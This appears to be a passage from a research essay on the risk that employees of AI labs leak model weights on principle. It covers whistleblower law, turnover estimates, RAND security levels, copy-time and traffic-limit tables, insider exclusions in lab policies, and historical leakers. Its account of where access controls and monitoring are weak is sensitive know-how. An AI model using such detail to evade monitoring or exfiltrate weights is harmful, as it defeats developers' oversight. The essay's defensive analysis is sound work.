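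| EU AI Act, together with the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive | A breach of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and in limited cases the public |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A breach of law, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security flaw that could let others steal weights | Government officials or people inside the company |

SB 53 sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, which means roughly that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

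The European rules give employees the most freedom to go public. An employee may do so if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action, normally within three months. She may also go public immediately if she has good reason to think the breach puts the public in imminent danger. In both cases, she must be reporting a breach of the law. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain paperwork, but it does not require any company to publish weights.

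The complaint that a model should be public therefore falls outside all three. These laws protect people who report wrongdoing or danger, and an openness advocate is objecting to a choice the company is normally free to make. She might argue that withholding the model is dangerous because hospitals can't use it to find their security flaws. Even if a court accepted that, the proposed federal act would let her tell an official about the danger but not publish the files. Bullock and Arnold note that it also wouldn't protect disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups. The act would protect someone who warns that a leak is possible, because it covers security flaws that expose weights.

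An openness advocate can sign letters, write articles and support legislation on open weights without needing whistleblower protection, as long as she reveals no secrets. California also forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities, a rule that probably covers campaigning for such legislation. The company could still pass her over for promotion, and she might find it hard to prove why.

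Some AI companies also publish whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published one in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the policy for lacking detail and for sending complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Anthropic prepared its own policy in late 2025, and OpenAI later updated its policy, according to The Information. These policies have the same limit as the laws. A company could easily add a separate way to challenge release decisions and get a written answer from whoever made them, without having to treat the challenge as an accusation.

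The journalist who wrote the Transformer article reported on Edward Snowden's leaks from the US National Security Agency. In his experience, almost all whistleblowers try official channels and fail before they approach the press. But reporters only meet the whistleblowers who approach the press. In the federal survey by Dungan and colleagues, most people who had reported wrongdoing never took it outside their organization.

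The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, is anonymously surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University and plans to publish a report. The answers could help estimate how many employees find the lawful outlets inadequate, but people with complaints may be the most willing to take part. The topics AIWI lists don't include whether companies should release their weights, so the survey probably won't show how many of the dissatisfied employees are openness advocates.

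### Research access and old models

A company can meet part of an advocate's complaint without publishing its best model, for example by giving outside researchers access. METR's six days at OpenAI led to a public report on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's own staff might have described in milder terms. Altman and Amodei have since promised outside evaluators continuing access.

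Access for outside researchers helps most with the complaint that nobody can check a company's science. It would help more if the researchers could examine the weights on the company's own machines and publish their findings without its approval. Access for a few American evaluators does little for an engineer who thinks that withholding weights is unfair to other countries, and it doesn't change who holds power. The October dismissals could also make the arrangement less reassuring to staff, since two of the three dismissed researchers said that OpenAI had objected to their contact with outside groups.

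A lab can also publish models once they are old. Elon Musk's xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when the model was about a year old, and Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. A promise like this gives an impatient employee less reason to leak the weights as the date approaches, but a new grievance if the company misses it.

Releasing an old model usually does little harm. If open-weight models are four months behind on average, a year-old model probably offers the public little that it can't already download. Scientists would still benefit, because they could repeat experiments on models that companies have retired. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It did not promise to publish them, but preserving them makes it possible to do so later.

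Releasing old models would do little to satisfy people who care about power or fairness, because they object that others have the best model now. A company may also refuse to release an old model because the model reveals techniques the company still uses, or has an ability that no open model has matched. For that reason, releasing every model after a fixed delay would be risky. A company could instead promise to review each model after a year and explain any decision not to release it.

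### What turnover does to the risk

Staff turnover may make a leak more likely, because more people get a chance to copy the weights. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic would lose about 11% of its staff a year, DeepMind 12%, OpenAI 18% and Meta 20%. These figures cover all kinds of staff and predate the upheavals of 2026, so the rate among people who can reach the weights may be quite different.

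Suppose 300 jobs at a company give enough access to copy the weights, and each year 20% of the people in them leave and the company replaces them. With 60 new hires a year, about 600 people hold these jobs over five years. But only 300 have access at any one time, so the total is 1,500 person-years of access, the same as if nobody had left. If each person with access has the same chance of leaking in any year, the expected number of leaks is that chance multiplied by 1,500. Doubling the number of jobs would double the person-years, so growth is a more direct cause of risk than turnover.

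Turnover raises the risk if people are more likely to leak when they are new or about to leave. Someone who took the job to leak would probably act soon after getting access. At 20% turnover, people in their first year hold about 60 of the 300 posts. If they were twice as likely to leak as longer-serving staff, the total risk would be 20% higher than if they posed the same risk as those staff.

People who leave are a risk for a shorter time. If each of the 60 people who leave in a year is ten times as likely as usual to leak during their last month, those months add up to five person-years but carry as much risk as 50 ordinary ones. This raises the year's total risk by 15%, from the equivalent of 300 ordinary person-years to 345. The company can remove most of that extra risk by ending access to the weights as soon as someone resigns, or just before it dismisses them. Korbak wrote that a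 security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

Turnover lowers the risk if the people who leave are the ones who object to withholding weights. Suppose that 10% of new hires are openness advocates, and that 40% of advocates leave each year compared with 20% of everyone else. The number of advocates in the 300 posts would eventually settle at about 16, compared with 30 if they left at the same rate as their colleagues. If only advocates would leak on principle, and all of them were equally likely to, this would cut the risk almost in half.

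Advocates are probably not all equally likely to leave, however. Those who are content to work on open models elsewhere will tend to leave, and they were never very likely to leak. Those who think resigning achieves nothing, because the lab's model would stay private, have more reason to stay. The 16 who remain could therefore account for most of the danger that the original 30 posed.

The well-known departures over safety may even raise the risk of a leak. Coxon and several of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 wanted more caution. When such people leave, openness advocates make up a slightly larger share of the remaining staff and have fewer colleagues to tell them why a model should stay private.

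## Who can copy the weights, and how easily

Most people at an AI company can use its models without having access to the files that contain their weights. An openness advocate who stays at the company can leak a model only if she can copy those files. The way the company sets up its computers and permissions mostly determines how many people can do that and how long a copy takes.

### How long a copy takes

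Companies seldom disclose the size of their withheld models, but Mistral states that its Large 4 model has 1.05 trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights. At two bytes each, a common format, the weights take up 2.1 trillion bytes (2.1 terabytes). A byte is eight bits, so that is 16.8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy the model over a network is this number divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

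| Limit on outgoing data | Time to move 2.1 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.7 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 47 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days |
| 1 gigabyte per month | 175 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 600 years |

Some home internet connections reach a gigabit per second, and data centers have much faster ones. If a company doesn't limit outgoing traffic, the size of the file is only a small obstacle, because a copy could finish before anyone looked at the logs. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, security staff would have almost three weeks to notice the transfer and stop it.

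The last two rows are RAND's examples of limits for researchers who need to run their own code on the weights. Even if 50 researchers pooled their monthly data allowances, they would need three and a half years to move the whole model. Open-weight models would almost certainly have overtaken it by then.

Limits like these are possible because using a model normally moves very little data. A thousand-token answer is about 750 words, or some 4,500 bytes, so the weights take up more space than 450 million such answers. But a developer sometimes has good reason to move the whole model, for instance to a new data center, and some experiments produce a lot of output. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought traffic limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought the limits were ineffective and would severely harm that work.

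The protection also depends on dangerous models staying large. A model a hundredth the size of Large 4 would take less than five hours to copy at 10 megabits per second. RAND acknowledges that traffic limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

### Why people need access

RAND's experts considered five settings in which a company has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, sale through an API, and use on a customer's own machines. Different people need access in each setting.

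During training, the computers regularly save copies of the unfinished model so that the run can resume after a failure, and the engineers in charge have to be able to load those copies. Once the model is on sale, other engineers load it onto many machines, often in several data centers, and repair the service when it breaks. Employees who only use the model for their own work need only the access a customer has.

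Evaluators can do most of their tests by asking the model questions, but some tests involve more, such as retraining the model to find out what it could do without its refusals. Interpretability researchers need to look inside the model because they study how its internal calculations produce its behavior. RAND found that popular software for this research gives users full access to the weights.

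Interpretability researchers are also the people most likely to find the science argument compelling, because they know how little an outsider can learn from a model's answers alone. People who believe in openness may therefore be more likely than other staff to have access to the weights. But many interpretability researchers chose the field because they worry about AI's dangers, which would make them less willing to publish a dangerous model.

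Sharing weights with a partner can give access to people whom the developer neither hires nor supervises. A cloud company that hosts a model, for example, owns the machines that hold the weights. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models to anyone except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Staff at both companies could still have had access, and the statement is now three years old.

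Few of these jobs require reading the whole file. A company can build software that lets a researcher fine-tune a model and see the results without handling the weights. Many more people can then work with a model than can copy its weights, but only if the company has built such tools and made people use them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each successive level describes the protection a company needs against a more capable attacker.

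| Level | Whom it should stop | How it deals with insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic training, and permissions limited to what each job needs |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Leaves them out of the threats it covers |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Cuts the number of people with access and requires two people to approve sensitive changes |
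| SL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and limits on output built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervises everyone who has access |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for preventing a principled leak. At SL2, the whole development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may make extra copies on the company's servers. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at this level. A company could meet SL2, with good passwords, encrypted files and guarded data centers, and still have dozens of employees who could each copy the model.

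At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few central places, and even authorized users work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, under strict output limits. At most 50 should have direct access, and only on computers cut off from other networks. At most 20 should be able to make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, should have to approve each copy.

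Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts access to the "low tens" of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND thinks better software would ease this conflict by letting researchers do more of their work without being able to copy the weights.

The levels are expert judgments about what ought to work. Nobody has tested them by comparing how often insiders steal weights at companies with different protections, and there are too few known thefts to make that comparison. RAND also stresses that the levels are not a formal standard, so two companies that claim to be at SL3 may mean different things.

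### What each defense does to a principled leaker

Reducing the number of people who can copy the weights helps, but it probably won't remove every openness advocate from the group. Suppose a company has 300 people with this access, and 7% to 12% of them think it should publish its models, in line with the rough estimates for researchers at closed companies. That makes 21 to 36 advocates. If the company cut the group to 20, it would expect one or two advocates to remain. The chance of at least one remaining would still be 77% to 92%, assuming the company chose the 20 without regard to their opinions.

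Requiring a second person's approval makes a bigger difference among the 20 people who still have access. If two of them are advocates, only one of the 190 possible pairs contains both. An advocate paired with anyone else would have to persuade that colleague to join a crime, and the colleague might report her. Most advocates would never leak anything, so even two who agreed about openness would usually refuse to leak the weights. But like-minded colleagues tend to work together, so a company gets more protection if it chooses the second person itself.

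Logging doesn't prevent copying, and a committed leaker may not care about getting caught. Against her, it is mainly useful for alerting security staff while they can still stop the transfer. Logging is therefore much more useful when combined with a traffic limit, which slows the transfer and gives staff more time to intervene.

These measures also help against outsiders who take over an employee's account, because an intruder gets only that employee's permissions. A company can therefore justify the measures without suggesting that it distrusts its staff.

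### What companies promise about insiders

Anthropic's public commitments exclude almost exactly the people who could leak weights on principle. In May 2025 the company activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, for models that might help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the range of insiders covered by the security part of the standard. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

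The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because it refers to access rather than skill. The May 2025 version of the policy defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covers an employee without such access who tries to break in, but not an engineer whose ordinary job involves those systems.

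Anthropic gave two reasons. First, it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. Second, it argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model do not significantly affect the risk.

The second reason applies to an employee who would steal a model to build a weapon herself, since a few more potential misusers hardly matter among millions of customers. It doesn't apply to a leaker who publishes the model, because that one person gives it to everyone. The first reason is stronger, because people often find jailbreaks and nobody is known to have leaked Anthropic's weights. But the company can fix a jailbreak once it learns of it, which it can't do with a published copy. A leak could therefore be much less likely than a jailbreak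 and still account for a good part of the total risk.

Anthropic's security may be better than the exclusion suggests. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists plans from October 2024 that included approval by several people, temporary rather than permanent access to weights, monitoring of that access, and research tools that don't expose the weights. The plans were not binding, but the company said many of the measures were already in place. When it activated ASL-3, it also announced limits on outgoing traffic, and the table of transfer times shows why such limits help. These measures would obstruct insiders even if the standard doesn't require protection against them.

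The policy's July 2026 version commits Anthropic to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it still does not require protection against the insiders excluded earlier. It also sets a goal of logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for worrying behavior by insiders, including AI systems. Anthropic describes such goals as public targets rather than firm commitments.

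Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry once AI can fully automate AI research. Under this standard, a developer should be able to show that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use that access to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the standard if other developers don't, because it fears that less careful competitors would take the lead.

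Google DeepMind bases its promises on RAND's levels. In February 2025 its safety framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Like Anthropic's standard, SL2 doesn't cover insiders. OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep investing in "insider threat safeguards", according to VentureBeat, but outsiders can't tell from that what one employee could do. None of these promises includes the number of people who can copy a model, which would be the most useful figure for estimating the risk.

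### Research secrets are easier to reach than weights

Many more people at an AI company can see how it builds its models than can copy the models themselves. In a November 2026 Reuters article carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company had kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work.

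The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some employees had warned executives and the board about these weaknesses since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and several concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

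OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim about the weights, but nothing in the employees' accounts contradicts it, and storing terabytes of weights in a code repository would be impractical. The article is therefore good evidence of wide access to OpenAI's methods, but it provides little evidence of how many people can copy a model.

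One of the employees' complaints is more relevant to the security of the weights. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the isolated environments in which researchers test new models. Staff often modified these tools without checking whether the changes had created weaknesses. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. In August an executive also moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. Such a large reassignment suggests that management thought the existing protections were inadequate.

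An outside test in July gave the warnings some support. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and then reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. They told OpenAI, which thanked them. They did not say they had reached any weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its techniques exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. One knowledgeable employee can be enough to give away a technique, sometimes by accident in a conversation or a conference talk. An employee can't give away a model's weights from memory, because there can be a trillion of them.

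To protect techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing a company into compartments whose members know only what they need to know. They concede that stricter compartments would restrict daily work more than protecting weights does, because researchers often have to combine ideas from different areas. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in July 2026. It had been giving its complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and it now promises them to at least 200 employees, partly because it is growing.

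Machine learning researchers feel much more strongly about sharing methods than about sharing trained models, and far more employees know the methods. So an openness advocate who decided to break the rules might well publish a technique rather than leak weights. That could help competitors a good deal and would seriously breach her contract. But it wouldn't give the public a model to run, and other developers would need a lot of computing power to use the technique.

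### Vetting staff and improving hardware

A company can also try to choose more carefully who gets access to the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) is an agenda based on the views of more than 20 people from industry, government and research. One of its priorities is for companies and governments to develop together a vetting process designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities.

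The ten most important priorities included two technical measures that would directly limit insiders, but did not include vetting. Confidential computing, ranked fourth, uses special processors to protect data even while a program is working on it, so someone who controls the machine still can't read the weights. The other measure, ranked eighth, was a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and run the model without releasing them. RAND's experts also strongly favored confidential computing in 2024, though it was not yet ready for everyday use.

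That ranking seems right for principled leakers. Vetting would do little to identify a conscientious engineer with a clean record, but hardware that blocks export of the weights works the same way regardless of what the engineer believes.

The agenda warrants some caution because three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and, as Gekker and colleagues disclose, could profit from several of the recommendations. Sella Nevo of RAND was also an author of all three reports on AI security discussed here, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among separate teams would be.

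## Earlier insiders who gave away protected technology on principle

There is almost no public record of how well AI companies' defenses work against principled leakers, but people in other fields have given away guarded technology for much the same reasons openness advocates give today. Theodore Hall, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, feared an American monopoly on it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie thought scientists should publish their results. A. Q. Khan resented a world in which only certain countries could have nuclear weapons. None of them did quite what a weight leaker would do, which limits how much we can predict from their cases.

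### Theodore Hall and Klaus Fuchs

Hall was 18 when he joined Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb for the secret American Manhattan Project during the Second World War. He worked on implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium to set off a nuclear explosion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, he said in 1997 that he had been "worried about the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons", particularly if a depression followed the war.

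In October 1944 Hall traveled to New York, supposedly to spend his 19th birthday with his family. The Nation recounts that he and Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard, each went looking for a Soviet agent and found one. The agents were skeptical until Hall showed them what he knew. Later that year he wrote a description of implosion, and Sax carried it to a Soviet officer.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, gave the Soviets more than Hall did, but for a different reason. He was a committed communist who believed that Russia was building a new world. His case is therefore better evidence that political loyalty can lead a scientist to pass on secrets than that fear of a monopoly can.

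Both men originally planned to tell the Soviets only that the project existed. In The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, an extract from his 1950 confession, Fuchs says of the Russians: "They wished to have more details and I agreed to supply them." At Los Alamos he gave them the principle of the plutonium bomb, which he considered the worst thing he had done. After returning to Britain he began to withhold some information, and in early 1949 he stopped passing it altogether. Someone who leaks model weights can't escalate gradually like this, because the first release gives away the whole model. That may deter people who would take a small first step, but it also means that a leaker who has second thoughts has nothing left to withhold.

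Hall had lawful alternatives, though none that would have ended the monopoly. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the project in 1944. The Nation attributes this to the exclusion of the Soviets, but Rotblat himself gave more weight to the news that Germany had given up on a bomb. That same year Niels Bohr, one of the most famous physicists alive, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project. They refused and agreed to have him watched. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard organized a petition asking President Truman to consider the moral questions the bomb raised. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, made every effort to stop the petition from reaching Truman.

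There is no sign that Hall tried to change the policy, though at 19 he had little hope of succeeding where Bohr had failed. He also couldn't move to a rival laboratory that published its bomb designs. An openness advocate at an AI company can move to one that releases its model weights, which is a reason to expect fewer people to follow Hall's example.

Colleagues caught neither man. Hans Bethe, who ran Fuchs's division, had thought him completely loyal and was astonished by the arrest. American codebreakers traced both men by reading Soviet cables, and they identified Hall in 1949, according to Bunk, a history website. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. The evidence against Fuchs was also too secret or too weak to use in court, and his conviction rested entirely on his confession, according to The National Archives. He received a 14-year sentence and served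 about nine years. *The Man Who Stole the H-Bomb* recounts that the judge assumed he had not acted for gain.

Hall escaped punishment partly because the Soviets also kept his secret. Publishing model weights would reveal the leak at once, so his case is a poor guide to what a weight leaker should expect.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb 49 months after the first American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). By a common estimate, Fuchs saved the Soviets one to two years. The spies therefore probably shortened the American monopoly rather than preventing a permanent one.

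ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) summarizes the journalist David Lindorff's case that Hall and Fuchs did the world a service by ending the US nuclear monopoly, which made mutual deterrence possible. Critics reply that an earlier Soviet bomb made Stalin bolder, for example in approving North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Neither side can show what would have happened in those one or two years without the leaks. In a statement quoted in his Los Angeles Times obituary (1999), Hall called his younger self "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself", but said he was "by no means ashamed of him".

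### How many people knew, and how many told

The rate of spying on the Manhattan Project looks tiny or alarming depending on who is counted. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses personnel records to estimate that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. The records show a peak of 125,310 employees, and at most a couple of thousand at Los Alamos. Historians know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos: Hall, Fuchs, the machinist David Greenglass and the engineer Oscar Seborer.

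| Group | People | People per known Los Alamos spy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hired by August 1945 | 485,000 | 121,000 |
| Employees at the peak | 125,310 | 31,000 |
| Los Alamos staff at one time | 2,000 | 500 |

The last row is the most useful, because most workers had nothing important to give away. According to the Nuclear Museum, construction workers and junior engineers learned only what their jobs required, while top scientists generally knew that the goal was a bomb. Even at Los Alamos, many people could not have described the design. Nobody has an exact count of those who could, but if there were 300, which is only a guess, Hall and Fuchs alone would mean that one in 150 gave it away.

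Turnover would lower these rates somewhat, since more than 2,000 people passed through Los Alamos. A few people at other sites also spied, including Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the project's Canadian side, but they hardly change the figures for the whole project.

One in 500 is at least 200 times the rate that Taylor and Snow estimated for treason among Americans with access to classified information. Los Alamos was unusual because the Soviet Union was an ally, many young scientists had communist friends, and Soviet intelligence was ready to receive whatever they offered. Klehr and Haynes (2019) report in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that Seborer's family had many links to Soviet spies. Of the four spies, only Hall is on record as acting mainly from fear of a monopoly, the motive closest to an openness advocate's, so the rate for that motive is one in 2,000.

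The count of four spies is also a minimum. Klehr and Haynes point out that the public knew only about Fuchs and Greenglass until 1995, when the US government released the decoded cables that exposed Hall. Seborer's role became public in 2019, although the FBI had learned of it in 1955.

Less serious leaks were common. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) reports that the project's official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations. Most of these probably involved careless talk, so they count as security failures but not as evidence of how many people leak on principle.

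The Soviets needed only one well-placed source, even if 499 people in every 500 kept quiet. Los Alamos National Laboratory judges in *The fourth atomic spy* (2021) that Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb and that his information was almost certainly the most useful. Seborer saw only part of the project. The damage depended much more on what the best-informed spy knew than on how many spies there were. Hall's account was still valuable as a check, because Soviet scientists had to consider that a single source might be wrong or planted.

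Leaked model weights would need less checking than the atomic bomb secrets that spies gave the Soviet Union, and no rebuilding. Only the head of the Soviet program, Igor Kurchatov, and later a few colleagues could competently evaluate the spies' material, according to the Wilson Center. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviets then used about 600,000 people to make their bomb. Someone who downloads a model's weights can confirm that they are genuine by running them, and with enough hardware could be using the model within days.

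Secrets were much easier to leak from Los Alamos than model weights would be from an AI lab, however, because Hall's description of implosion fit on a sheet of paper. The rate of leaking at Los Alamos is therefore better evidence of how many people may be willing to break secrecy than of how many could succeed in leaking weights.

### Joliot-Curie's refusal to wait

Joliot-Curie broke no binding rule. In early 1939 his team in Paris was studying fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction. Szilard, then in New York, wrote to him on 2 February that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists might need to stop publishing. He promised to cable if the physicists agreed on anything.

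No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on the physicists' letters and interviews, reports that Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed proposal on 31 March. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to record who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the results privately. Physicists at Columbia University had already held back their own papers, and leading British physicists supported the plan. Joliot-Curie considered it and cabled back, "My opinion is to publish now."

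Joliot-Curie's team published partly on principle, since he believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. But the team also expected others to publish first, which could lose them credit and money for work on nuclear power, and a news report had wrongly suggested that Americans had already announced the same result. They thought a bomb was many years away. As far as they knew, the request not to publish came from only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department, and Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously from Bohr or a leading American scientist.

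On 22 April the team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the paper may have prompted a similar warning in the Soviet Union. Publishing this basic result helped start several weapons programs, including one in Germany, the country Szilard feared most.

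Enrico Fermi, who led the Columbia experiments, believed just as strongly in publishing, and his first response to Szilard's idea was "Nuts!" But after a long discussion he said he would abide by the majority. In 1940 he and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he did so after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him too. German scientists got the carbon measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

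Fermi is the more encouraging example for an AI company, because he thought secrecy was wrong but complied when colleagues he respected had decided on it. In June 1940 Gregory Breit helped win over other physicists by setting up a committee to review American fission papers before publication and promising that authors would eventually get credit with the original date. But the desperate state of the war made agreement easier, and a company can't count on its staff feeling the same urgency.

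Joliot-Curie was also deciding about his own team's results. His closest counterpart today is a company head who publishes the company's own model after a rival asks for restraint. An employee who publishes someone else's weights would also have to justify releasing work that belongs to others, which Joliot-Curie never had to do.

### The anonymous posting of RC4

RC4 is a cipher, a way to scramble data so that only someone with the key can read it. RSA Data Security, a California company, kept RC4's workings secret and licensed the cipher to Apple, Microsoft and others. On 9 September 1994, someone posted code for RC4 to the Cypherpunks mailing list, whose members promoted cryptography to protect privacy.

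The poster used a remailer, a service that hides a sender's identity. According to a copy of the header and opening lines in *Alleged RC4 source code (message header only)* (1994), the poster said only that they had tested the code and that it was compatible with RSA's toolkits, and gave no reason for the release. The choice of mailing list fits a belief in open cryptography, but it fits a prank or a grudge against RSA almost as well.

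The poster may not have been an insider. King (1994), in *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*, thought that someone had apparently broken a nondisclosure agreement. A user called sterndark (1994), who reposted the code with mock outrage, said it came from reverse engineering (working out a program's design from the finished product). The poster would count as an insider if they were a licensed customer who broke a contract, but not if they were a stranger who took apart software bought in a shop.

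Chen writes in *Pandora's Mailbox* that RSA lost its secret within hours, as copies spread and simple tests confirmed the code was genuine. The company promised legal action, and its president said the FBI and US Customs were investigating. The dispute had faded by December, according to *DDJ article on RC4* (1994), a piece from a programmers' magazine. No one has publicly established who the poster was.

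This case supports the science argument, because the disclosure let outsiders study RC4, and users were safer for knowing its weaknesses. Roos (1995), in *A Class of Weak Keys in the RC4 Stream Cipher*, found that at least one key in 256 made the start of the cipher's output partly predictable. Researchers later found worse flaws, and in 2015 the body that sets internet standards banned RC4 from secure web connections. King also reported that the disclosure might help RSA by dispelling some customers' suspicion that RC4 contained a hidden way to eavesdrop.

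The RC4 posting is the closest match in form to a weight leak, because it gave everyone a working copy that nobody could recall. Its effects are a much weaker match. A good cipher should stay secure even when an attacker knows how it works, because the key protects it. The posting therefore mainly threatened RSA's business, whereas a model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous because of what it does when people run it. The RC4 code was also only a few hundred lines long, far smaller than a set of model weights, so the poster's success in staying anonymous is weak evidence that a weight leaker could do the same.

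### A. Q. Khan and the case for a fairer distribution

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company. Urenco enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges, which concentrate the type that reactors and bombs need. Khan was not a senior nuclear scientist. According to an opinion article in Arab News that defends him, he saw important centrifuge designs because his employer asked him to translate them.

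India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. In the Washington Examiner's *Q&A With A.Q. Khan* (2009), Khan said the test convinced him that Pakistan needed a similar program. He wrote to the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, met him that December, and then went back to his Dutch job until he left for good at the end of 1975. Khan was offering his services to a government, not protesting Urenco's secrecy, so he had no obvious reason to argue with his employer first.

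Frits Veerman, a colleague of Khan's, had reported his suspicions, but the Dutch authorities did not arrest Khan. According to The Independent's *The mysterious world of Pakistan's Dr Strangelove*, a Dutch court later convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage and sentenced him to four years, but an appeal court overturned the verdict. Khan said that he had done nothing wrong, that the letters at issue asked for information that was already public, and that the court had quashed the case on procedural grounds. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and celebrated him as a national hero.

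Khan often described his work as a matter of fairness. In a letter to the German magazine Der Spiegel, quoted in Rediff's *How Dr Strangelove stole the bomb* (1998), he attacked the "holier than thou" attitudes of the Americans and the British, who had vast nuclear arsenals. In an interview, he said the West had singled him out partly because he broke its monopoly, and asked why Israel could have nuclear weapons but its neighbors could not.

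Pride was clearly one of Khan's motives. In the same interview he marveled that a country unable to make bicycle chains had mastered uranium enrichment, and complained of professional jealousy at home. The evidence on profit comes mostly from his later career. *Shopping for Bombs* (Corera, 2006) describes him as revered in Pakistan and known in the West as the leading black-market dealer in nuclear technology. In 2004 he confessed on television to passing nuclear secrets to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He later insisted that he had never sold anything and that money had played no part. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the UN's nuclear agency, believed that Khan had ideological motives, while many others in the network took part for business reasons.

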